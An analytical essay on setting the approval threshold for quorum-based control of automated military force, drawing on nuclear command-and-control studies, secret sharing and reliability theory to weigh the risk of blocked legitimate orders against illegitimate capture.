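# Choosing the quorum for control of automated force: the always/never dilemma

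## The always/never requirement and what a quorum is

The always/never dilemma is the conflict between making a weapon work whenever the proper authorities order its use and making it unusable in every other case. The term comes from the study of nuclear command and control, the people, rules and machinery a state uses to manage and release its nuclear weapons. The same conflict arises for any force that a government needs in an emergency and would fear in the wrong hands. It is especially severe for automated force, meaning armed or policing machines that carry out orders without soldiers or police officers who could refuse. One way to control such machines is a quorum, a rule that a set number of designated people must approve before the force can act. Requiring more approvals makes it harder for a small group to seize the force, but easier for one to block its use in a real emergency.

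### The two demands and the third

Feaver (1992), in *Guarding the Guardians*, a study of civilian control over American nuclear weapons, set out the two demands that the weapons should always launch when the proper authority gives the order and never otherwise. Scott Sagan described what this meant for Cold War commanders in a passage from *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which Milan transcribes in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. Political leaders wanted forces that could strike a huge variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, on any day of the year, even after a catastrophic nuclear attack on the United States. They also wanted no serious weapon accidents, accidental detonations or unauthorised use. Sagan concluded that they had asked for the impossible, and that the military had done worse than people knew at the time but better than anyone should have expected.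 He attributed its failures to the inherent limits of organisations, not incompetence.

A quorum mainly addresses unauthorised use, one of the things that Sagan's commanders had to prevent. It does not prevent accidents, such as a bomb going off because someone dropped it.

Both demands have serious reasons behind them. Feaver (2017) explained in testimony to the US Senate, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, that an adversary who believes a clever first strike could disable the arsenal has a strong incentive to strike early in a crisis. A weapon that might not work can therefore help cause the attack it is meant to deter. The reason for the "never" demand is that a single unauthorised detonation might start an escalation that nobody could stop.

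A code lock shows how the demands conflict. American weapons stationed near possible battlefields carried permissive action links, devices that block the firing mechanism until someone enters the right code. Without the code, a thief or a crew acting on its own cannot use the weapon. But a loyal crew cannot use it either if an enemy kills the people who hold the code or cuts the lines needed to send it. Anderson (2020) reports in *Nuclear Command and Control* that, from the late 1970s, there was concern that a Soviet strike on the American leadership could make the whole arsenal unusable in this way. Giving crews the code in advance removes this danger, but it again allows a crew acting on its own, or a thief who obtains the code, to use the weapon.

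Some safeguards interfere less with proper use. Nuclear warheads also carry sensors that prevent detonation unless the weapon has gone through the physical conditions of real use. A missile warhead must experience zero gravity, and an artillery shell must experience an acceleration thousands of times that of gravity. A proper launch creates those conditions anyway, so the sensor should seldom block it. The US Department of Defense accordingly treats safety and reliability as separate properties, where safety concerns how things fail and reliability concerns what must work. Feaver also told the senators that earlier leaders had found improvements that did not make the dilemma worse. A required approval is different because a proper order does not automatically supply it. Somebody has to be alive, reachable and willing to give it. Quorums are therefore among the safeguards for which the conflict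 between "always" and "never" is hard to avoid.

The third demand is civilian control. Feaver and Geers (2017) describe in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* how American policymakers early in the nuclear age wanted far more civilian control over nuclear weapons than over conventional ones, which turned the dilemma into a trilemma. A measure can serve one of the three demands at the expense of the other two. The example they give is pre-delegation, which gives subordinates authority in advance to act if their superiors cannot be reached. It favours "always" but weakens "never" and civilian control. For a quorum, the third demand means that who holds the keys matters as well as how many people hold them. If seven generals all had to agree, a rogue launch would be unlikely, but no civilian would have a say in the decision to launch.

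### Who can act, and when

States have responded to these demands in two broad ways, which Feaver calls assertive and delegative control. Under assertive control, political leaders centralize both the decision and the physical means of carrying it out. This guards well against accident and misuse, but it slows the response and exposes the arsenal to decapitation, an attack that kills the leaders or cuts them off. Under delegative control, lower commanders hold usable weapons and have discretion over their use. This keeps the arsenal ready, but *The Fulcrum of Fragility* (Arceneaux and Feaver, 2023) points out that the state then relies almost entirely on its officers' professionalism to prevent unwanted use.

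The two types are less distinct in practice than in theory. Narang argued in *A New Framework for Thinking about Regional NC3* (nuclear command, control and communications) that sorting states into one type or the other has hampered analysis, because every state must at some point give the people who fire the weapons the ability to do so. Arceneaux and Feaver agree, and sort states by whether this happens in peacetime, early in a crisis or late in one. They call the middle case conditional control.

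Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, uses Russia as an example of the middle case. In peacetime Russia stores warheads apart from its ballistic missiles, and an order to use them requires the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff to act together. He expects Russia to move warheads to the bases and remove the code locks early in a crisis. A lock removed that early protects against misuse mostly in calm times, when the temptation is probably weakest. A complete description of a quorum therefore includes how long the lock stays on.

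### What a quorum is

Suppose n people or offices are key holders for some force, meaning that each one's approval counts towards unlocking it. Under a k-of-n quorum, any k key holders can unlock the force and fewer than k cannot. The number k is the threshold. A one-of-one quorum is a single ruler who can unlock the force alone. A three-of-five quorum works whenever any three key holders agree, even if the other two are dead, out of contact or opposed.

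The Soviet submarine B-59 operated under a three-of-three quorum in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. American ships were dropping practice depth charges near it to force it to the surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun and that he should fire a nuclear torpedo at an aircraft carrier. According to Anderson, three senior officers had to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. The rule met the "never" requirement. But if war had begun and Moscow had wanted the torpedo fired, the same rule would have let one officer block the launch.

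Analysts disagree about how much requiring several approvals reduces readiness. Brendan Green's *Donald Trump and Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, published in War on the Rocks, opposes such a requirement for American launches, arguing that it tilts too far towards "never". His best evidence comes from the Soviet Union. In 1977 the CIA learned that a Soviet launch needed several authorisers, and Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, told President Carter that the Soviet Union might struggle to launch while under attack unless the three men involved stayed constantly in touch. By Green's account, this discovery and other intelligence led to a more aggressive American posture. Lewis and Tertrais's *Pressing the Button* (2019) compared all nine nuclear-armed states and found no evidence that adversaries regard collective decisions as less credible. Brzezinski's advice is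 in tension with that finding, at least for one adversary at one time. But his advice concerned a response that had to come within minutes, so it applies less where the key holders have longer to assemble.

### Quorums enforced by mathematics and by procedure

A designer can enforce a quorum with cryptography, so that nobody can assemble the unlocking key without enough holders. To split a key between two people, the designer can give each person a number and make the key the sum of the two, which is how banks manage the keys of cash machines. This is better than the obvious method of cutting the key in half, which lets each person know half of it. Both methods need everyone to take part, so they fail if one holder is dead or unwilling. George Blakley and Adi Shamir independently found the general solution, secret sharing, in 1979. Anderson writes that nuclear command helped to inspire the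 work, in the hope of a backup system that would let combinations of office holders or field commanders jointly arm a weapon if the leadership was gone.

Shamir's version uses the fact that two points fix a straight line and one point does not. The key is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point on the line. Suppose the key is 5 and the line is y = 5 + 3x, with arithmetic that wraps round at 11 as the hours on a clock wrap round at 12, so that only the numbers 0 to 10 occur. At x = 1, 2 and 3 the line has heights 8, 0 and 3, which are the three holders' shares. Any two holders can recover the line and read off the key. For the first holder alone, every key from 0 to 10 fits some line through his point. A key of 5 needs a slope of 3, a key of 6 needs a slope of 2, and so on. If the dealer picked the slope at random, each key is as likely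 as it was before the holder saw his share. For a threshold of three, the dealer uses a curve with an x² term, which takes three points to fix, and for a threshold of k, a polynomial of degree k − 1. Real systems use far larger numbers, but in every case any k holders can rebuild the key, and k − 1 holders learn nothing about it from their shares, however much computing power they have.

A quorum can also rest on procedure. To launch an American intercontinental missile, two officers at the launch console must each insert and turn a key. Lewis and Tertrais describe several variants of this two-person rule, which require two codes or two parts of one code, a second official present to verify the order, or separate chains of command for launchers and warheads. In such arrangements, everything needed for the act may already be close at hand, kept divided by a mixture of hardware, rules and the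 people who follow them. An officer who overpowers his colleague and takes the second key may have defeated the rule.

Procedures also decay without malice. In 2007 an American bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana carrying six live nuclear warheads without its crew knowing. Anderson lists the checks that should have caught the error. The storage handlers worked from an out-of-date schedule, the ground crew did not look through the glass portholes that would have shown which warheads were real, nobody at the control centre checked the identification numbers that the driver called in, and the navigator did not look at the wing that carried the live missiles. Anderson concludes that people slack off when they expect others to check. A cryptographic quorum does not fail in quite this way, because the lock stays shut if too few holders supply their shares, but holders can still approve something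 without reading it.

The mathematics has other limits. A stolen share works as well as one that its owner gives freely, and the mathematics has no bearing on whether an order is lawful. Whoever deals the shares normally sees the whole key at the start, and once k holders have combined their shares, whoever runs the machine that combined them can get the whole key too. Feaver's ranking of the parts of a command system fits these limits. He argues that rules matter more than hardware, and that people, whom he calls "wetware", matter more than rules. Cryptography provides very strong protection against k − 1 holders acting alone, but the rest of a quorum's protection depends on the quality of the officials and the rules around them.

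### Why machines raise the question again

Nuclear quorums have never been the only check on a launch, because the people who carry out the order might refuse. Lewis and Tertrais distinguish authority, the legal right to order the use of a weapon, from ability, the physical power to carry it out. In several states one leader holds the authority alone, but no leader has the ability alone, because the order must pass through a chain of people, from the officer who carries the president's briefcase to the crews with keys and safe combinations. At the height of the Watergate scandal the US defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told commanders to check with him or Henry Kissinger before they executed any launch order from President Nixon. Lewis and Tertrais also cite a submarine captain who indicated that he would insist on confirmation and a reason for a launch order in peacetime. But they expect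 that, given military discipline, crews would obey in the vast majority of cases.

Still, governments have wanted to keep people in the launch sequence. Feaver told the senators that engineers could have removed them decades ago, but that every generation of leaders had thought the idea foolhardy.

Coups have similarly depended on other people's obedience, usually that of many more people. A president who wants to shut down a parliament needs officers to pass on the order and soldiers to surround the building, and any of them may stall, warn someone or refuse. Machines that carry out any valid command remove that need, so the check that many people used to provide, reliably or not, rests with the few who can issue one. Automation also makes the "always" requirement harder to meet, because locked machines can't act until the approvals arrive, whereas soldiers under attack can defend themselves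 while their superiors argue.

In a hypothetical country, the army consists mostly of autonomous ground units, meaning armed vehicles and robots that move, hold positions and fire without an operator for each one. Seven officials hold the keys: the head of government, the defence minister, the presiding officers of the two chambers of the legislature, two judges of the highest court and the chief of the general staff. A secret-sharing scheme keeps the units locked in their depots until k of the seven approve an order. The number seven is arbitrary, and k is the quorum to be chosen.

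In a blocking failure, a legitimate order is not carried out because too few key holders approve it in time. For example, a neighbour's army invades and the law plainly permits the country to defend itself, but the units stay in their depots while the invaders advance because the approvals do not come. In a capture failure, someone gets the k approvals needed to use the units illegitimately. For example, a head of government who has just lost an election might use bribes, threats, theft or a false report of an uprising to get the approvals, then send the units to surround the parliament before the new members can meet. Nuclear weapons can serve most of their purpose without being fired, as long as adversaries believe they would be. Ground units have to leave their depots to stop an invasion, and each time the key holders release them for a good reason, the units are also free to do harm.

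## How the threshold and the number of key holders set the two risks

In the hypothetical country, seven officials hold keys and the designers still have to choose k. Their choice determines how many officials it takes to seize the ground units and how many it takes to keep the units in their depots during an invasion. Counting gives both numbers, but working out how likely each failure is takes some probability theory, and choosing between them requires judging how bad each would be.

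### Counting the coalitions

A capture coalition, the smallest group whose approvals unlock the force, has k members. A blocking coalition is the smallest group whose absence or refusal prevents a quorum. If n − k holders drop out, exactly k remain and can still unlock the force, so a blocking coalition needs one more member and has n − k + 1. The two sizes have the same sum at every threshold:

k + (n − k + 1) = n + 1

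With seven key holders, the sizes of the smallest group that can seize the units and the smallest group that can immobilise them always add up to eight. At k = 4, each group has four officials. At k = 6, a usurper needs six officials, but any two can stop the country from defending itself. For any fixed n, raising k by one means that a usurper needs one more approval and that blocking takes one fewer refusal.

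A designer who wants more protection against both failures therefore has to add key holders. If capture should require x holders and blocking should require y, then the threshold k is x and the number of key holders n is x + y − 1. For example, a system in which each failure requires five people needs nine key holders. If capture requires five people and blocking requires three, it needs seven.

One person can also contribute to both failures. Suppose plotters bribe an official, who approves their order to surround the parliament and then refuses when the lawful government tries to send the units against them. The quorum withstands a group of such turncoats only if the group is smaller than both the coalition needed to approve an order and the coalition needed to block one. A threshold near the middle makes the smaller of these coalitions as large as possible. Seven holders with k = 4 withstand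 three turncoats. Six holders withstand only two, whether k is 3 or 4, which is no better than five holders with k = 3.

A low threshold also allows two rival governments to use the force at the same time. Two separate groups of k holders need 2k people, so they can exist whenever k is at most n/2. Suppose n = 7, k = 3 and both candidates claim to have won an election. Three key holders side with one candidate, three side with the other and the seventh abstains. Each side can then unlock the units and send them against the other. At k = 4 this can't happen unless somebody approves both orders, because any two groups of four out of seven share at least one member. In general, two quorums share at least 2k − n members, so at k = 5 at least three officials would have to approve both sides' orders. The overlap protects against this only if those officials refuse, because a secret share can be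 used more than once.

Blocking the force takes more key holders than capturing it when n − k + 1 is greater than k, which for whole numbers means that k is at most n/2. Any such threshold also allows two rival quorums to form, which is a reason to require at least a majority, whatever the probabilities are.

### The chance of each failure

Let a be the probability that a key holder fails to approve a legitimate order because of death, lost communications or refusal. Let c be the probability that a holder approves an illegitimate order because of a bribe, a threat, a stolen key or a lie. Suppose for now that every holder has the same a and c, and that holders fail independently, so one holder's failure does not change the probability that another fails.

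The chance that exactly j of the n holders miss a legitimate order is then C(n, j) × a^j × (1 − a)^(n−j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of n. The blocking risk is the sum of these chances from j = n − k + 1 to n. The capture risk is the same sum with c in place of a and j running from k to n.

For example, suppose there are five key holders, with a = 10% and c = 5%. At k = 3, a blocking failure requires at least three of them to miss the order. There are ten ways for exactly three to miss it, each with a probability of 0.1³ × 0.9², which add up to 0.81%. The cases where four or five miss it add another 0.05%, for a total of 0.86%.

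| Threshold k | Holders who must miss to block | Blocking risk | Capture risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.001% | 23% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.86% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 2 | 8.1% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 1 | 41% | 0.00003% |

A quorum can be unreliable even when its members are reliable. Each of these holders responds to nine in ten legitimate orders, but a rule requiring all five to respond fails on four in ten. Raising the threshold from k = 4 to k = 5 is a very poor trade-off, because it adds 33 percentage points of blocking risk and removes only about 0.003 percentage points of capture risk.

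The blocking risk applies to each legitimate order, and the capture risk to each illegitimate attempt. If the holders' failures are independent from one order to the next, a government that sends out its ground units ten times at k = 4 has a 57% chance of at least one blocking failure. A risk that looks tolerable for a weapon a state may never fire can therefore be far too high for a force it uses every year.

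### Adding key holders

Adding holders without changing the threshold makes blocking less likely and capture more likely. If the five holders become seven and k stays at 3, the blocking risk falls from 0.86% to 0.02%, but the capture risk rises from 0.12% to 0.38%, because plotters have more people to try. Raising k along with n reduces both risks. With the same a and c, the smallest majority gives these figures:

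| Quorum | Blocking risk | Capture risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 10% | 5% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 0.73% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.27% | 0.02% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.09% | 0.003% |

On these assumptions, there is no reason to stop adding key holders. Reliability engineers study the same problem in systems whose parts can fail in two opposite ways. *Optimal designs of (k,n-k+1)-out-of-n:F systems (subject to 2 failure modes)* (1991), whose title includes the two coalition sizes, k and n-k+1, concludes that no pair of k and n maximises the average profit of such a system. If the parts are independent and cost nothing, a larger system can always do better.

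But adding just one holder sometimes achieves nothing. Eyal's *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design* (2021) studies how owners of digital money should combine several keys. In its model, an owner can lose a key, or an attacker can copy or steal it. A stolen key is like a turncoat, since the attacker can use it and the owner no longer can. When theft was the only danger, the chance of failure generally fell exponentially as keys were added, but adding one key to an odd number of keys did not help. In the same way, six officials withstand no more turncoats than five.

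Eyal also found a way around the problem. With four equally reliable keys, small and similar chances of loss and copying, and a 1% or 2% chance of theft, the best rule allowed either one particular key plus any other, or the remaining three together, to unlock the money. This works like a 3-of-5 quorum in which one person holds two keys. It makes good use of a fourth key holder, but in a government the official with two keys would be an obvious target.

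In practice, the next key holder a government recruits may also be less trustworthy than the last. Eyal raises this possibility for companies that spread their keys among more employees. Suppose the designers in the five-holder example add two less reliable officials and move from 3-of-5 to 4-of-7. The newcomers could each miss 25% of legitimate orders and approve 18% of illegitimate ones without raising either risk. But if widening the group lowers the standard for everyone, so that all seven approve 10% of illegitimate orders, the capture risk is 0.27%, more than twice what it was with five.

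Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev (2018), in *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a draft report for the US standards institute NIST, warn against assuming that a higher threshold directly means higher security. Each key share is another thing to attack, so they argue that the benefit depends on how hard it is to compromise more shares than the scheme can tolerate. If the same bribe or malware works on every key holder, a larger group adds very little security. The small percentages above all assume that key holders fail independently, so they don't hold when a common cause makes several fail together. Collecting more approvals can also take longer, which matters when the force has only minutes to respond.

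### The best threshold

To choose between the rows of the five-holder table, a designer has to say how much a capture failure matters compared with a blocking failure. Let W be the expected cost of illegitimate orders succeeding relative to legitimate ones failing, with each cost multiplied by how often such orders arise:

W = (frequency of illegitimate orders × cost of a capture failure) / (frequency of legitimate orders × cost of a blocking failure)

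If a capture failure would do a hundred times as much harm as a blocking failure, but illegitimate orders are a hundred times rarer than legitimate ones, then W = 1. The best threshold minimizes the blocking risk plus W times the capture risk.

Consider what happens when the designer raises the threshold from k to k + 1. The outcome changes only when exactly k holders approve. If the order is legitimate, the higher threshold now blocks it, and the chance of this is C(n, k) × (1 − a)^k × a^(n−k). If the order is illegitimate, the higher threshold now stops it, and the chance of this is C(n, k) × c^k × (1 − c)^(n−k). The number of ways to pick the k holders is the same in both cases and cancels out. The higher threshold is therefore worth having if

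W × c^k × (1 − c)^(n−k) > (1 − a)^k × a^(n−k)

Taking logarithms and solving for k shows that the designer should keep raising the threshold as long as k is below

K = [ln W + n ln((1 − c)/a)] / ln[(1 − a)(1 − c)/(ac)]

The best threshold k is the smallest whole number at or above K. With the five holders, K is 2.19 when W = 1, so the best threshold is 3. The best threshold rises to 4 when W = 1,000 and falls to 2 when W = 0.01.

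We can interpret the formula by treating each holder's answer as evidence about the order. In the example, a holder approves 90% of legitimate orders and 5% of illegitimate ones, so an approval is 18 times as likely when the order is legitimate. A refusal or silence is 9.5 times as likely when the order is illegitimate (95% against 10%). If three holders approve and two do not, the evidence favours a legitimate order by 18³/9.5², or about 65 to 1. Unlocking the force on three approvals is therefore right only if W is below about 65.

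Each additional approval that replaces a refusal multiplies this ratio by 18 × 9.5 = 171. A threshold of 3 is therefore best for any W between about 0.4 and 65, and a threshold of 4 for any W between 65 and about 11,000. Because these ranges are so wide, two officials whose values for W differ tenfold may still choose the same threshold.

The formula has been in the engineering literature for decades. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Qualitative Properties of Profit-Making k-out-of-n Systems*, characterised the best k for systems whose two kinds of failure have different costs. Sah (1990), in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, gave an exact formula for it, equivalent to the one above. The systems are made of components such as relays, which may fail to close or fail to open when they should, and a system closes if at least k of its n components close.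 Sah pointed out that the same mathematics describes a committee that accepts a project when at least k of its n members vote for it.

Sah also shows that adding a holder always raises K by less than one. In the five-holder example it raises K by 0.44, so the best threshold rises by about four for every nine people who join. Sah further shows that the best proportion of approvals changes with the size of the group unless W is exactly 1. When W is above 1, smaller groups need a larger proportion. For W = 1,000, K is 71% of n with five holders but 46% with fifty, because a large group provides more evidence.

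The formula applies only if holders are more likely to approve a legitimate order than an illegitimate one. Sah showed that otherwise the best choice is one of the two extremes, no lock or unanimity. If officials approve the head of government's lawful and unlawful orders at the same rate, their answers carry no information. No middle threshold is then better than both extremes, and W alone determines whether the force should be always available or as hard to use as possible.

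The seven officials in the hypothetical country are unlikely to be equally reliable. In *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997) derived the best rule for yes-or-no choices by a committee whose members may differ in ability. The rule gives each member's vote a weight and requires the weights of the approving votes to reach a set total. In the notation used here, a holder's weight is ln[(1 − a)(1 − c)/(ac)], using that holder's own a and c. A holder with a = 10% and c = 5% has a weight of 5.1. A judge who is just as available but approves only 0.1% of illegitimate orders has a weight of 9.1, and a minister with a = 30% and c = 20% has a weight of 2.2.

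Designers can approximate such weights by giving some people more shares. But they would need to measure each official's honesty, and explain to the judge and the minister why one of them counts four times as much as the other. A plain k-of-n quorum is somewhat less accurate, but it avoids that argument. Because all its keys count equally, plotters also have no most valuable key to target.

### Studies of digital keys

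Owners of a cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin face a similar choice. A bank can replace a customer's lost password once he proves his identity, but nobody can replace a cryptocurrency owner's lost keys. If too few of the owner's keys survive, he loses the money, and if a thief collects enough of them, the thief can take it.

Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, modelled this choice as one between security and usability. They describe a rule that needs m of n keys by the fraction τ = m/n. The owner has enough keys with probability p(τ), an attacker has enough with probability q(τ), and both probabilities fall as τ rises. If V is the value of the money, the expected loss is

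(V/2) × p(τ) × q(τ) + V × (1 − p(τ))

The right-hand term covers the cases in which the owner can't reach his own money and so loses all of it. The left-hand term covers the cases in which he and the attacker both have enough keys. Ray and Saraswathi assume that each then has an even chance of getting to the money first.

To get an exact answer they set p = 1 − aτ²/2 and q = 1 − bτ²/2. Their a and b are not the probabilities for individual holders that appear above. They measure how quickly a higher threshold shuts out the owner and the attacker. The expected loss is then smallest at

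τ* = √((b − a)/(ab))

which requires b to be greater than a, so that a higher threshold hinders the attacker more than the owner. With a = 1 and b = 2.5, the values that Ray and Saraswathi use for their graph of the losses, τ* is 0.77, between 3-of-4 and 4-of-5. The owner can then reach his money only 70% of the time, and the attacker has enough keys 25% of the time. These numbers illustrate the method and are not estimates of real risks. The curves are a convenience too, since with these values q is −0.25 when every key is necessary, and no probability can be negative.

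Ray and Saraswathi's most surprising finding is that better security should lead the owner to choose a higher threshold, not a lower one as one might expect. They argue that keeping keys in a safe, for example, reduces the expected loss from theft, which makes a high threshold cheaper overall. They find that better usability, such as engraving a key on a fireproof plate, also raises the best threshold.

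When key holders are independent, their conclusion about usability often holds, but their conclusion about security does not. In the five-holder example with W = 1, reducing the chance that a holder misses a legitimate order from 10% to 1% raises the best threshold from 3 to 4. Reducing the chance that a holder approves an illegitimate order from 5% to 1% lowers it from 3 to 2. Sah proved that K rises with c whenever W is at least 1. If few officials are corruptible, two or three approvals are strong evidence that an order is legitimate, and requiring another mostly adds delay and refusals.

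The disagreement comes from the shape of the curves. In Ray and Saraswathi's model, a higher b weakens the attacker and also makes each increase in the threshold more effective against him, so better security automatically makes high thresholds more attractive. For a group of officials, it seems better to start from how each official behaves, as Sah's formula does. But that formula leaves out rival governments. If a country followed it and lowered the threshold to 2-of-5, two separate pairs of officials could each unlock the force, so the country might well prefer to stay at 3.

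Ray and Saraswathi treat 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 as equivalent because both require two-thirds of the keys, though they acknowledge that the two may differ in practice. This simplification matters more for armed force than for money. With the values of a and c from the five-holder example, 2-of-3 has a blocking risk of 2.8% and a capture risk of 0.73%. 4-of-6 has a blocking risk of 1.6% and a capture risk of 0.009%, about eighty times lower than the capture risk for 2-of-3.

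They also value theft and lockout equally, at V. That is reasonable for an owner, who loses the same money either way, but a government has no such reason to treat a coup and a lost battle as equally bad. If both sides had enough keys, two rival governments would be giving orders to the same army, which is worse than an even chance of losing the money. Even for digital money, Eyal counts this case as a complete failure, because the owner and the thief can bid against each other to have their payments processed first until almost nothing is left.

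Chang and Tsay (2025), in *Optimizing Failure Rates in Trustee-Based Recovery Systems*, applied the same kind of calculation to a system in which trustees help someone recover a lost private key. They combined an insecurity rate and an unreliability rate into one failure rate. They calculated it at each threshold for six trustees, then found the best threshold for each number of trustees. A designer can set a target failure rate and use the results to choose a threshold k and a number of trustees n that meet it.

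Chang and Tsay took some of their inputs from published data, such as studies of the passwords people choose, but they assumed that 0.1% of trustees would be unavailable and noted that the real figure would be known only after deployment. An assumption like this can change the best threshold. In the simpler model of independent holders, with six people, c = 5% and W = 1, the best threshold is 5 if each holder misses 0.1% of legitimate orders and 3 if each misses 10%.

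### The cost of reaching agreement

Economists have studied a related trade-off in the design of constitutions. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, asked what voting rule a rational person would choose before knowing which decisions the group would face. The more people who have to agree, the less he needs to fear that others will impose a decision that harms him. They call this harm an external cost, and it falls to zero under unanimity because he can veto anything. But reaching agreement takes more time and effort as the required number of people rises. The best rule for him minimizes the sum of the external cost and this time and effort.

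External costs correspond roughly to capture failures, and the costs of agreement to blocking failures. In both theories, the best threshold depends on the balance between the two. Buchanan and Tullock thought that a person would want something close to unanimity for decisions that could severely harm him, such as taking away his property, and would accept a less demanding rule for most ordinary business of government. In another chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, they conclude that unanimity would always be best if the costs of agreement were almost zero. Similarly, in the best-threshold formula, the best k rises to n as the chance that a holder misses a legitimate order shrinks towards zero.

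Their account also explains why a holder might refuse. At a low threshold, somebody who demands too much for his approval gets nothing, because the others can turn to someone else. Under unanimity everyone's consent is needed, so each person can try to claim the whole benefit of the agreement. Buchanan and Tullock therefore expected bargaining costs to rise steeply as the rule approached unanimity. For a quorum, this means that a varies with k. A presiding officer whose approval is essential during an invasion might demand a change of government first. If such demands doubled each holder's chance of missing an order from 10% to 20%, the blocking risk for 5-of-5 would rise from 41% to 67%. The five-holder table therefore probably understates the blocking risk at very high thresholds.

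At the other end of the scale, Buchanan and Tullock distinguish a rule under which any one person can act for the group from a dictatorship, in which only one named person can. They expected the any-person rule to be worse for an ordinary member. In their example, any resident of a town can order repairs to his own street at everyone's expense, so the town spends far too much on roads. The risk of capture is also higher under the any-person rule. It is 5% with a single key holder who approves 5% of illegitimate orders, and 23% with a 1-of-5 quorum of such people.

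In Buchanan and Tullock's theory, unanimity protects everyone because everyone has a vote. The comparison is limited because only seven people in the hypothetical country have one. If all seven agree to keep an unpopular government in power, they have followed the rule, and the rest of the population has no veto. Raising k makes such an agreement harder to reach, but even at k = 7 the population's protection depends on whether the seven would lose anything from a coup.

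### What the designer still has to estimate

None of these formulas gives a value for W. How bad a coup would be compared with a failed defence is partly a political judgement, and an opposition party may well rate a coup as relatively worse than the head of government does. The frequencies are also hard to know, because coups and invasions are rare in most countries and the past may be a poor guide once machines have replaced soldiers. W may also depend partly on k, the threshold it is being used to choose, because the threshold may change the frequencies. If plotters need six officials instead of three, fewer of them may try. If an enemy knows that two absences would immobilise the army, it has more reason to attack.

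Each threshold is best over a wide range of W, so a rough estimate of W may be enough. The probabilities for the key holders are harder to estimate. Eyal describes studies of how often each kind of loss occurs as "critically missing", even for digital money, where people often lose keys. A government could estimate how often officials miss legitimate orders by holding surprise drills. An official with the same chance of failing every drill would need to pass 59 in a row before his superiors could be 95% confident that this chance was below 5%.

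Estimating c is harder still. A test works only if the official believes the illegitimate order is real, because he will reject it if he suspects a test. An official who has rejected dozens of false orders from examiners might still approve an illegitimate one from a president who controls his career or threatens his family.

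## When a few key holders block force in a real emergency

The formulas above use one number, a, to cover every reason a key holder might miss a legitimate order. A designer who wants to reduce it has to know which reasons apply, because a remedy for one may not help with the others.

### Why approvals do not arrive

Some key holders may be out of reach because they are dead, asleep, on an aeroplane or cut off by the attack that created the emergency. Deputies help with this problem. Lewis and Tertrais report that some nuclear-armed states have devolution procedures, which pass launch authority to another office, such as a government minister, if something happens to the president or prime minister. But a deputy is one more person for plotters to bribe, and plotters who prefer the deputy have a reason to get rid of the holder.

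Other holders are alive and willing but have lost the means to approve. An official may have forgotten his passphrase, or the device that stores his share may have broken. Even an association of cryptographers could not read its own election results after a trustee lost his key. A lost share causes no trouble on ordinary days, so nobody may notice the loss until the emergency. Drills in which every holder uses his share would reveal most such losses. A deputy would not help if he relied on the same broken device.

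Some key holders may refuse to approve an order. Designers can't treat every refusal as a malfunction, because a quorum exists to allow justified refusals. A refusal is justified if the order is illegitimate or rests on a mistake, such as a false warning of attack. It is mistaken if the order is sound but the holder doubts it. A holder who knows the order is sound may still refuse as a bargaining threat, to get something such as a seat in the cabinet, or because an enemy has paid him. Mistaken refusals and refusals for gain can cause blocking failures.

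A key holder often can't tell whether his refusal is justified. Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, describes four outcomes when an American president receives a warning of nuclear attack. If the warning is false and he holds fire, the result is a close call. If it is true and he responds, deterrence has failed but the response has not. The two disasters are holding fire during a real attack and launching because of a false warning. Training key holders to approve more readily makes the first disaster less likely and the second more likely. Drills and spare devices avoid this trade-off, so it makes sense to try them before pressuring people who might refuse.

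### How long a quorum takes

Even willing holders can cause a blocking failure by answering too late. Suppose five holders receive a request at the same moment and each takes 10 minutes on average to approve it. Their delays are independent and exponentially distributed, so a holder who has not yet answered is equally likely to answer in the next minute no matter how long he has already taken.

With five people still to answer, the first approval takes an average of 10/5 = 2 minutes. Four people remain, so the next approval takes another 10/4 = 2.5 minutes, and the one after that another 10/3 = 3.3 minutes. The average wait for three approvals is therefore

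10/5 + 10/4 + 10/3 = 7.8 minutes

On average, the fourth approval takes 5 more minutes and the fifth another 10, so unanimity takes 22.8 minutes, almost half of it spent waiting for the last person.

If there is a deadline, the chance of meeting it matters more than the average response time. Each holder answers within 15 minutes with probability 1 − e^(−15/10), or 78%. The binomial sums from the previous section then give the chance that enough holders answer in time.

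| Threshold (of 5) | Average wait | Within 5 minutes | Within 15 minutes | Within 30 minutes | Within 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 min | 92% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 4.5 min | 65% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 7.8 min | 31% | 92% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 12.8 min | 8% | 69% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 22.8 min | 1% | 28% | 77% | 99% |

The table assumes that every holder eventually approves. If each holder instead has a 10% chance of never approving, as in the earlier five-holder example, the chance that 3-of-5 meets a 15-minute deadline falls from 92% to 84%. 5-of-5 then has at most a 59% chance of meeting any deadline, because more time helps only when holders are slow, not when they have died, lost their shares or firmly refused.

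Whether key holders decide one after another or at the same time can matter as much as the threshold. If each holder waits for the previous one to approve before considering the request, three approvals take 30 minutes on average and arrive within 15 minutes only 19% of the time. Cautious officials might wait like this even without a rule requiring it, if nobody wants to commit first. Larger groups are not necessarily slower. A 4-of-7 quorum takes 7.6 minutes on average, slightly less than 3-of-5, because it doesn't have to wait for its three slowest members.

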